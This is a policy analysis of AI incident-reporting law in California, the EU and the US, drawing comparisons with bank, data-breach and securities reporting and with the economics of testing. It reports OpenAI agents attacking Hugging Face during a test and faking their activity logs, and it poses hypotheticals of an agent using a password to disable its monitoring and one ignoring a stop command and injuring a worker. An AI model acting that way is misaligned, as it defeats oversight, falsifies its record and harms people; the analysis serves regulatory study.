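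The injury condition also applies to loss of control, a term that SB 53 leaves undefined. This part of the definition would not cover an agent that ran uncontrolled on the internet for a month without injuring anyone.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Lawyers could argue over whether the resulting harm must reach the death, injury or damage threshold before a developer has to report it. It probably must, because the definition covers only risks of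 harm on that scale.

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it offers the state its best chance of an early warning. Its exemption for testing is narrower than news reports have implied, because it covers only tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, and METR found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Read literally, the exemption may not have covered that test. Whether the episode was reportable would then depend on whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 doesn't say how to judge that.

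Officials have tended to describe the definition by its largest numbers. At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Bauer-Kahan summarised the conditions as the computing and spending thresholds plus injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. Snow, whose office receives the reports, did not correct this, although a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person, and deception can be reportable even if it injures nobody. Bauer-Kahan also asked whether the office had received any reports, and Snow gave no number.

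### Three invented events

In the earlier example, an agent used an administrator's password to switch off its monitoring. It injured nobody, so only the deception category could cover it. One lawyer might argue that the agent plainly subverted the developer's monitoring and that an agent willing to do this is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Another might argue that it used a valid password, misled no one and was only doing routine programming. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody outside the company will hear them.

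Suppose an intruder copies the weights of the same developer's best model. The developer discovers the theft the next day and knows of no resulting harm. Even on a plain reading of the definition, it does not have to report the theft, however dangerous the model is.

Finally, an agent running a frontier model controls the conveyor belts in a warehouse, ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's arm. The developer probably has to report this within 15 days because a loss of control caused a bodily injury, although it could argue that the warehouse's own software failed. Of the three events, this one fits the definition most clearly but has the least to do with the catastrophes that SB 53 was meant to address.

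### What the legislature meant to leave out

Much of this narrowness was deliberate. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators had limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, excluded models below the computing threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A California Senate press release on the bill had listed "loss of model control" as a reportable event without mentioning injury.

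Not all the changes favoured developers. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, but the final law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

SB 53 has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident" for its whistleblower protections. This definition, in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes theft of model weights that damages only property. It also covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whether or not it passes the computing threshold. The same theft can therefore be a critical safety incident under one chapter of the law but not the other.

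A legislature can reasonably keep a mandatory duty narrow to make penalties fairer and to spare companies and officials a mass of trivial reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. A voluntary channel could collect reports of events that fall below a high mandatory threshold. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only of critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold, not of near misses with the most capable models.

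### Europe's causal test

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights obligations (Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). It sets no minimum number of victims, but disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them.

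Because the definition of a serious incident includes harm caused "indirectly", a provider can't avoid the duty to report just by pointing to the person who made the final decision. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 gives the example of an AI system that produces a wrong medical analysis and harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it. The provider would still have to report, as it would if a flawed credit assessment led to a refused loan, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The draft also takes a broad view of what can go wrong, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime (Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*).

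The 15-day reporting deadline in Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves room for a narrow reading. It runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. But an incident is serious only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it had finished investigating the cause. The Act also requires providers to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, which weakens this argument but does not rule it out.

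Europe would treat the three invented events differently from California. The stolen weights caused none of the listed harms, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The broken arm would be reportable if it counted as serious harm to health and the system or model fell under one of the two European duties. The agent that switched off its monitoring caused none of the listed harms either, so the developer would probably not have to report it unless the AI Office considered it a serious cybersecurity breach.

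*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under EU law and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The paper warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

The Commission's draft guidance limits the Article 73 duty to breaches of fundamental rights where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as with critical infrastructure. This avoids duplicate reports, but the authority responsible for AI may have to learn about a power-grid failure from a different regulator.

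### Four ways to tell the authority less

A company minimises its reporting when it uses a choice left open by the law to keep information from the authority, not when it follows a law that is deliberately narrow. It can do this through how it classifies an event, when it decides that the event qualifies, how it counts incidents and what it writes in its reports.

#### Classifying below a threshold

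Suppose an agent's cyberattack destroys a logistics company's records, and estimates of the damage range from $800 million to $1.3 billion, depending on how the lost data is valued. SB 53 counts intangible property but provides no method for valuing it. A developer that adopts the $800 million estimate because it avoids a report is minimising. If the damage had been $10 million on any estimate, the developer would not have had to report it, because the legislature set the threshold at $1 billion.

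Managers of listed companies make a similar judgement when they decide whether a cyberattack was important enough to tell investors. In a 2018 study, Amir, Levi and Livne used share prices to infer which attacks companies had withheld. If share prices fall further when outsiders expose an attack than when the company announces one, companies may be holding back their worst attacks. But investors may also be punishing the concealment, so the size of the fall is an imperfect measure of how serious the attack was.

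Officials can also miss an event that a company has reported if it is filed under a mild category. A 2021 study by Lalani and colleagues looked for deaths filed under other categories in the US medical device database. The regulator has a report of each such death, and the text may mention it, but an official who counts deaths by category will miss it. California's form has no field for a category, which avoids this problem but leaves officials to sort the reports themselves.

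#### Delaying the finding

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the law does not define discovery. Suppose the agent switches off its monitoring on 3 March and engineers suspect the cause two days later. The lawyers do not meet until 20 May, when they decide the event qualifies. If the company treats that meeting as the discovery, it can report on 4 June, 93 days after the event. The US securities regulator's cyber incident rule has the same problem, because its deadline runs from the company's own finding that an incident is material.

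The legislature gave developers 15 days, but an honest investigation may need longer to establish what happened from millions of log lines. Honest delay differs from minimisation in that people were investigating in the meantime. A regulator could check this only from internal records, some of which may no longer exist. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this may be too short when an attacker has compromised an agent gradually.

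#### Splitting one event into several

SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe applies to "a single incident". Suppose a group of agents attacks 400 companies on the same day through the same flaw and does $3 million of damage to each, for a total of $1.2 billion. The attacks pass the threshold if the developer treats them as one incident, but fall far below it if the developer treats them as 400. The legislature presumably wanted to stop unrelated small losses from adding up to a catastrophe, but these losses are related, since they share a cause, method and date.

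Combining incidents in one report can be just as misleading when each would be reportable alone. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times, and someone was injured each time, it could file a single report about "a recurring containment issue". Officials would learn that the problem existed but not how often it occurred.

#### Filing vague or redacted text

California's legislature chose a short form, presumably to keep reporting quick. A developer with little information can fill it in briefly and honestly, but one that knows how its agent got the password and leaves that out is using the short form to withhold the useful part. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. That rule might cover a report that left out something vital, but it is hard to prove that a vague sentence is misleading. Outright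 lies are easier to prove, and prosecutors have brought cases over concealed incidents.

The law's redaction rule covers the safety documents that developers publish, not the incident reports they send to the state. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so developers have less need to redact them.

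Redaction limits what the public can learn from US crash reports for automated driving. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in 12 months. When a company has had the narrative redacted, outsiders can still count the crash, but they can't read the company's account of what the car did. The regulator can still read the full text, so redaction harms its investigations less than a vague report would. The information is lost to researchers, rival manufacturers and anyone who wants to check the regulator's conclusions.

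### Remedies and their costs

Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to drop the injury condition. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would do this. Three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The developer would have to report within 72 hours. The theft of the weights would clearly be reportable, and the case of the agent that disabled its monitoring probably would be too.

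The crash figures suggest that an injury condition can exclude most reported crashes. Since 2021 the federal regulator has received reports of only 218 injury-related crashes and two fatalities involving automated vehicles. Even if all of them had happened in the 12 months that produced 927 reports, at least 76% of that year's reports would have concerned crashes without injuries. Many of those were probably minor scrapes, and a broad reporting trigger for AI incidents would likewise bring in many events from which officials would learn little.

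A broad trigger could also change how developers train their models. If every escape from a test environment had to be reported to the federal government, developers would have more reason to build models that don't try to escape. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that training could instead teach models to try only when nobody is watching, and either outcome would look like fewer incidents. It also says the bill should define loss of control, since a company can read an undefined trigger narrowly even if it requires no injury.

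Precise triggers are easier to enforce. SB 572, a California bill on driver-assistance systems, would count a system as involved if it was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A manufacturer then couldn't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the system had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. A similar rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent disables monitoring for more than ten minutes. The rule would be clear, but it would miss an agent that disabled monitoring for nine minutes, and developers would know exactly what they didn't have to report.

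Worked examples in official guidance can settle doubtful cases without new legislation. The Commission's medical example does this for causation, and California could publish one about an agent with a valid password. Examples take little effort to write, but they go out of date quickly because new kinds of agent misbehaviour keep appearing. Companies may also assume they needn't report a case that isn't on the list.

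None of this would improve a report that consists of two uninformative sentences. The FRONTIER Act would require little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, leaving further requirements to later regulation. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They suggest including the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and any available record of its steps. They focus on attacks against agents, but most of these fields would also help officials understand an agent that misbehaved without being attacked.

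Detailed fields take time to complete and may expose trade secrets or personal data. A central store of such reports would also attract attackers, as the experts noted. The EU's arrangements for general-purpose models ease the time burden by spreading the work out. A developer files a first report quickly, updates it every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and completes a final report within 60 days after that. In California, where amendments are optional, officials would probably learn more from a required second report than from a shorter first deadline.

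Legislatures could also require companies to record their decisions not to report. SB 53's reporting section has no such requirement, but European data protection law already requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. For the agent with the password, half a page would be enough to record what happened, when staff first suspected it, which words of the definition the lawyers thought it failed to meet, and who approved the decision. An inspector could then check whether a company always decided doubtful cases the same way, how long its reviews took, and whether several entries described the same event.

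Honest companies would have to spend some staff time keeping the record, because they would write up many events that turned out to be trivial. The bigger difficulty is that plaintiffs would want the record as evidence. Breach lawyers tell their clients not to create documents like a dated note that the developer considered an incident and decided against reporting it. Without some protection from use in lawsuits, companies would probably keep the entries as vague as the reports.

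## Defensive over-reporting and floods of notifications

Defensive reporting is safer for a company when the law punishes a missed report but not a needless one, and reporting does the company little harm. If enough companies report defensively, officials receive more reports than they can read and may not examine a serious incident that was reported. American banks have worked under such rules since 1996. Regulators of data breaches and listed companies have faced milder versions of the problem.

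### How more reports can tell the authority less

Consider a hypothetical year with 1,000 doubtful events, 10 of them serious, and an authority with the staff to examine 50. If companies report all 1,000 and officials pick 50 at random, they find 0.5 serious cases on average (10 × 50 ÷ 1,000). If companies report only the 100 events they think likeliest to be serious, including nine of the 10, and officials again pick 50 at random, they find 4.5 on average (9 × 50 ÷ 100). They find nine times as many serious cases from a tenth of the reports, although one serious case is never reported. To find as many when companies report everything, officials would have to examine 450 events.

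*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of how fines can push banks from the second situation into the first. Banks must tell the government about transactions they suspect of being money laundering, which here includes terrorist financing. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal, which is high if the transaction is probably laundering and low if it is probably legitimate. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government learns only whether the bank filed, because the bank can't fit everything it knows about its customer on a short form.

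The government next decides how hard to investigate. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, so it investigates reported transactions harder than unreported ones. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank with a low signal will therefore file anyway if:

c ≤ q × I × F

Here c is the cost of filing, q the chance that the transaction is laundering despite the low signal, I the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, and F the fine. A company makes the same kind of comparison when it decides whether to admit an incident, except that the bank loses only some staff time by filing.

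In an invented example, a report costs $200 to prepare and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. Transactions with a high signal have a 1-in-100 chance of being laundering, and those with a low signal have a 1-in-10,000 chance. The bank will report high-signal transactions once the fine reaches $200,000, and low-signal ones too once it reaches $20 million. Between those amounts, the bank reports only high-signal transactions, so the government learns something from a report. The true lower limit is above $200,000, because the fine must also be large enough to give the bank a reason to monitor transactions at all.

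If the fine is above $20 million, the bank reports every transaction, so a report no longer shows which ones are more suspicious. The government then catches no more laundering than if the bank had done no monitoring or filing, and that work is wasted. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first, then drop back to where they started. The drop is sudden here because there are only two signals. With many levels of suspicion, a bank would presumably start reporting progressively less suspicious transactions as the fine rose.

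Over-reporting gets worse when reports are cheap to file. If software cut the cost of a report from $200 to $20, the bank would start reporting every transaction once the fine reached $2 million. If filing is cheap enough compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report every transaction. Takáts therefore proposed charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks were no poorer on average.

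The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that fears terrorism investigates harder, so a missed case is more likely to surface and banks have more reason to file defensively. If the 10% in the example became 20%, the limit would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Yet American fines rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

All of this assumes that the bank is what Takáts calls an honest informant, which has nothing to hide but is unsure about its customers. Lowering fines would be a poor way to deal with a company that knows an incident was serious and would prefer that nobody found out.

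### Suspicious activity reports

American banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Takáts found that the early figures fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions, however, declined after peaking in 1999. FinCEN's director at the time complained of "defensive filing" in a speech published as *Remarks of William J. Fox*.

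That is suggestive, but it covers only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Later research gives the theory mixed support. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential Italian data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up with an intervention, and the extra reports were not all low-quality. Pressure on a bank that reports too little can evidently produce useful information. In the model's terms, the Italian banks may still have been below the point at which more pressure does harm.

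*Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025) finds that across EU countries, a larger volume of reports is associated with more convictions later, but doubling the reports goes with less than double the convictions. This result is milder than the fall in prosecutions that Takáts described. It is also only a correlation across countries and years with different laws and prosecution priorities.

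Filing has kept growing in the United States, from 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases that year. About 20,000 of the year's reports, or roughly 0.4%, named suspects of five FBI programmes. Other agencies use the reports too, so 0.4% is not the share that proved useful, but it gives an idea of how many reports are filed for each one that bears on an FBI case.

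Treasury officials now say openly that their reporting system produces waste. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, Hurley (2025) told compliance staff that regulatory pressure had led to more and more "not so useful" reports. One example was reports of "structuring", which means splitting up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold for a separate currency report. Banks were filing these reports even on businesses they knew to be legitimate, and sometimes closing those customers' accounts. Banks also spent a great deal of time re-examining customers they had already reported.

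In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators issued guidance on these points, with a warning from Hurley against "overwhelming the system with noise". Under the guidance, as reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, banks also need not document a decision not to file a SAR. Regulators had only encouraged such records, but Hurley said institutions faced growing pressure to keep them.

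This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to record their decisions not to report. The record makes not reporting more work, and a company that needs two hours to justify not filing and one hour to file will file. A short record would help. The case for having one is stronger for AI developers than for banks, because a bank makes these decisions about its customers, usually in large numbers, while a developer makes fewer of them and makes them about itself.

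FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform in April 2026. Once a bank has properly set up a programme against money laundering, regulators could bring certain enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. The reform was still a proposal in October, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reviewed it. FinCEN wants to give banks 12 months to adapt after it issues a final version.

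The proposal is close to Takáts's advice, since it would reduce a bank's expected penalty for a single missed transaction. It would keep heavy penalties for wilful violations. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty yet against a broker-dealer. But Hurley also wants to judge banks partly by how rarely they miss activity they should have caught. If examiners count misses but not needless reports, banks will still have a reason to file when in doubt.

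### Data breach notices in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires organisations to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. An organisation that doesn't know the risk must therefore notify, and many will still know little about it after three days. Britain applied the same regulation at the time, and its Information Commissioner's Office soon complained of over-reporting.

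In a breach notice, unlike a bank report, the organisation is reporting its own failure. The British complaint suggests that embarrassment doesn't always keep the number of notices down, at least when they go to a regulator and the failure is small.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a higher threshold for reporting data breaches as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Organisations would have to notify the regulator only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). Suppose a clinic emails one patient's appointment letter to another patient, who promises to delete it. At present the clinic must notify the regulator unless it concludes that harm is unlikely. Under the proposal it would have to notify only if it found that serious harm was likely, so it would no longer need to report doubtful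 cases.

Two other parts of the package could have the opposite effect. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission wants a common reporting template and a single platform, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reporting incidents under several laws. Both would save honest organisations time, but they would also make needless notices easier to file, which under Takáts's model leads to more of them. The higher threshold will probably matter more, because it changes what an organisation has to do when in doubt.

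The proposal is not yet law. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, although they would receive fewer notices as a result. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The EU institutions will next hold three-way talks, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the threshold could still change there. Until a final text takes effect, organisations must keep to the current threshold and 72-hour deadline.

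### Early filings under the SEC's cyber rule

Since 18 December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those important enough to matter to an investment decision. They report them under a new heading, Item 1.05, on the form they use to announce major events. The deadline is four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, so in principle no company needs to file before making that decision.

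Many companies filed anyway. In many of the Item 1.05 notices from the first five months, companies said they had not yet determined whether the incident was material, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents*. The deadline seems to have made some companies hurry, although a deadline that depends on the company's own finding can also invite delay. The rule requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay", and a company that has already told the market is hard to accuse of stalling. Some may also have wanted to reassure customers before the press reported the incident.

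In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (21 May 2024), Gerding, the director of corporation finance at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked companies to disclose incidents that were immaterial, or whose materiality was undecided, under a heading other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01. Otherwise, he warned, investors might mistake a trivial incident for a serious one, or the reverse, and the notices would "dilute the value" of Item 1.05. He stressed that voluntary notices were welcome. The SEC didn't raise the threshold or reduce any penalty, and a company that later finds its incident to be material must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days.

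This is an easy remedy for the central problem in Takáts's model, which is that officials can't tell from a report how worried the sender is. In the example of the 1,000 events, companies could file all of them and mark the 100 they considered most likely to be serious. Officials would examine 50 of the marked reports and find 4.5 serious cases, just as before, and would still have the other 900 on file. This works only if companies feel safe leaving a report unmarked. If the authority punishes a company for putting a serious event in the lower category, the company will mark everything, and officials will have to pick at random again.

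### What trivial reports are good for

A report that looks worthless alone can become useful when compared with others. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of investment scams run from overseas call centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the analysis drew on 33,904 reports and traced about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. The reports averaged about $375,000 each, and a bank looking at one such payment could not have seen the scale of the fraud.

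Tax investigators make a similar case for small cash reports. In nearly half of the investigations that the criminal branch of the American tax agency opened in 2025, the main suspect had a currency report for less than $20,000 (IRS, 2026). Overall, 11.7% of its investigations began with a bank filing of some kind. This is better evidence that filings are useful than the agency's finding that almost 89% of its investigations had a filing associated with the main suspect. Banks file more than 21 million currency reports a year, so many people who handle cash will have one whether or not it helped to catch them.

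Currency reports are also weak evidence of defensive reporting. Banks file them automatically for transactions above a fixed amount, without judging whether the transaction is suspicious, so nobody infers anything from the fact that one was filed. A flood of reports does the most damage where officials rely on the company to judge what deserves attention.

Software could reduce the damage by sorting the reports. Suppose a program picked out 100 of the 1,000 events in the example, including six of the 10 serious ones. Officials examining half of its selection would find three, which is much better than 0.5 but worse than the 4.5 they would find if the companies themselves had chosen well. The program can use only what is in the reports, so if a bank clerk was suspicious because a customer seemed frightened but didn't report that, the program can't take it into account. But it can compare reports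 from many companies, which no single company can do.

The same technology also lets companies produce reports faster. Takáts predicted twenty years ago that technical progress would cut the cost of reporting and make floods more likely. AI may help banks raise fewer false alarms, as Hurley hopes, but a bank that fears fines more than paperwork could also use it to write more reports.

Needless reports can also harm people outside the bank. Takáts mentions that a false report of money laundering once named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. Ordinary customers can be harmed when banks close their accounts on thin suspicion, but newspapers are less likely to cover their cases.

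### Where AI reporting could produce a flood

Frontier developers are unlikely to overwhelm regulators with reports under the present American laws, because there are few developers and the laws define incidents narrowly. These narrow definitions also exclude some serious incidents. Suppose ten developers each filed 100 doubtful reports a year, which would be extremely cautious. The state would receive 1,000 reports, or about four per working day, which a small office could read in full.

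Developers also have more to lose from reporting than banks do. A bank reports on its customers and usually does itself no harm, whereas a developer reports on its own agents and may face lawsuits and bad publicity. Those losses act like a very large reporting fee, except that they discourage reports of embarrassing incidents much more than reports of dull ones.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's monitoring software goes down during a power cut. The developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the outage legally counts as an incident and, if it does, a one-in-five chance that the state would find out and impose a $1 million fine. Staying silent would then cost $20,000 on average. If a report takes $5,000 of staff time and nobody would sue over a power cut, the developer files. The same developer may well hide a break-in by an AI agent if the bad publicity would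 cost it $50 million. An authority could therefore receive too many trivial reports and too few serious ones from the same company, and cutting the fine to reduce the trivial reports would make the serious ones even rarer.

Automation could also allow a small number of developers to produce a flood of notices. A nervous developer could have an AI system draft one for every unexplained alert in its logs, and 50,000 notices a year from one company would be enough to overwhelm an emergency agency. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a named engineer to read and sign each report. The hour this took would discourage unnecessary reports much as Takáts's fee would, but without a payment.

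California's channel for the public is a more likely source of large numbers of reports in the near term. Members of the public face no penalty for failing to report, so they have no reason to report defensively, but many will not know the legal definition of an incident and may report anything a chatbot did that alarmed them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that an authority has to weigh the reliability of such reports against the work of processing them. Officials can at least keep public reports in a separate queue so that developers' reports don't get lost among them.

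The EU AI Act carries a greater risk of flooding authorities with reports. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will cover every provider of such systems, from makers of recruitment software to makers of medical devices. To use invented figures again, if 5,000 providers each filed five reports a year, authorities would receive 25,000, which is 25 times as many as from the ten nervous frontier developers. Many providers will be small firms without a specialist lawyer. They will have to decide whether an AI system "indirectly" led to a harm, or whether a biased ranking of job applicants breached fundamental rights, and they can face much larger penalties than under California's law.

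Shared models could multiply the reports further. If 300 recruitment tools run on the same general-purpose model and an update makes it reject older applicants, 300 providers may each report the fault. Officials who read the reports separately would see 300 minor problems in different products. Adding a field to the form for the model's name and version would cost almost nothing and would let officials sort the reports by model. They would then find the cause within days and have better evidence than any single report could give them.

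Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the amount of documentation to the severity of the incident, and combining overlapping reporting systems so that companies don't tire of filing. They also warn that reading reports is expensive. The United States expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, though Bommasani and colleagues judge the benefits are likely far larger.

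American hospitals have broad reporting duties and still fail to report most of the events they should, so a broad duty with many reporters doesn't automatically cause a flood. Enforcement probably explains part of the difference between hospitals and banks, since bank examiners look for missing reports and banks have seen competitors pay enormous fines. If national authorities in Europe rarely check, many providers will probably report little or nothing, and if the authorities begin by fining firms for single misjudged events, other providers will start reporting everything. The American bank proposal is a reasonable model for avoiding both outcomes. An authority following it would fine providers that have no working system for finding incidents or that knowingly hide one, but would only require a correction for an honest mistake about a doubtful case.

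## How reporting duties can discourage testing and monitoring

Most reporting duties begin when a company learns of an incident or a danger, so a company has less to report if it does not look for problems. Economists have worked out when this incentive will lead companies to test their products less or watch their staff less closely, and how the law could prevent it. The evidence on how companies have behaved is less clear than the theory.

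### A test that no longer pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is deciding whether to test a new agent for one flaw, a habit of hunting for passwords. The test costs $1 million, and there is a 10% chance that the agent has the flaw. Finding it would save the developer $30 million in later liability, and repairing it would cost $5 million. On average, the test gains the developer $1.5 million:

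0.1 × (30 − 5) − 1 = 1.5

Now suppose that the developer must report the flaw if it finds it, and that a report costs $20 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. The test then loses $0.5 million on average, so the developer drops it:

0.1 × (30 − 5 − 20) − 1 = −0.5

The authority gets no report, and any flaw stays in the agent. In this case the public would have been safer without the duty.

The more a report costs, the likelier a flaw has to be before the developer will look for it:

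| Cost of reporting the flaw | Chance of a flaw above which the test pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| $10 million | About 7% |
| $15 million | 10% |
| $20 million | 20% |
| $25 million or more | Never |

Developers will therefore give up speculative tests before they give up tests for flaws they already suspect. This is a loss, because speculative tests are the ones that can reveal dangers nobody expected.

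A legal duty to run the test would lead developers to run it again if the expected penalty for skipping it were above $0.5 million. This would happen, for example, if inspectors caught one in ten developers that skipped the test and fined each of them more than $5 million. But inspectors would have to know which test to demand, which is hard when the flaw is new.

The calculation also changes if an undiscovered flaw is likely to come out later. If the flaw causes an incident that the developer has to report, testing only brings forward a cost that the developer would have paid anyway. With these figures, the test is worth running again once the chance of such an incident is above 25%. Victims and journalists who uncover incidents can therefore encourage companies to test as well as to report.

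A reporting duty discourages testing mainly among developers that expect to obey it. A developer that intends to break the law has less reason to cut back on testing, because it can run the test, fix the flaw quietly and file no report, and it faces a penalty only if it is caught.

### Liability and insurance

The test was worthwhile only because of liability. If victims rarely won in court and finding the flaw saved only $14 million, the test would lose $0.1 million even without a reporting duty.

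Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how liability rules affect companies' search for risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It therefore gains the full benefit of preventing harm and looks for risks as much as society would want, according to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and how much it searches depends on details such as whether courts treat a failure to investigate as careless. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper that negligence can make companies search too much, because a company that learns how to meet the standard of care avoids all liability.

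Shavell's model does not predict the loss of testing in the password example because, in that model, investigating never makes a lawsuit or a fine more likely. Under a reporting duty, investigating can make either more likely, because the company must share what it finds with the authority, and perhaps plaintiffs will see it too.

Insurance can also give companies a reason not to learn how dangerous they are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model risk-averse companies that don't know whether an accident would do large or small damage. An uninformed company can buy insurance at an average price. A company that finds out can choose the right precautions, but its insurance will cost more if the damage would be large. Some companies are therefore better off uninformed, even though information is free in the model. If AI developers could insure their agents at an average price, they might similarly prefer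 not to find out how dangerous their own agents were.

### Telling customers about bad results

Companies also test products to reassure buyers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares companies that must publish whatever they learn about a product's dangers with companies that may withhold it. When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't be sure it is hiding bad results, because it may not have tested.

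Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company earns $100 million if buyers know the product is safe, $20 million if they know it is risky, and $50 million if disclosure is compulsory and nobody has tested it. If the company must publish its results, testing raises its average earnings from $50 million to $60 million, so it will pay up to $10 million for a test.

If the company may hide bad results, suspicion might reduce the earnings of any company that reports no results to $40 million. A company that tests then earns $100 million half the time and $40 million the other half, or $70 million on average, compared with $40 million if it doesn't test, so it will now pay up to $30 million for a test. Companies will run tests that cost between $10 million and $30 million only if they may hide bad results.

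Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure warns buyers about every danger that companies find, but companies test more when disclosure is voluntary and so publish more favourable results. Polinsky and Shavell found this trade-off both when companies face no liability and when they are liable only for negligence. The trade-off disappears under strict liability, because buyers know that the company will compensate them for any harm and so don't need the test results.

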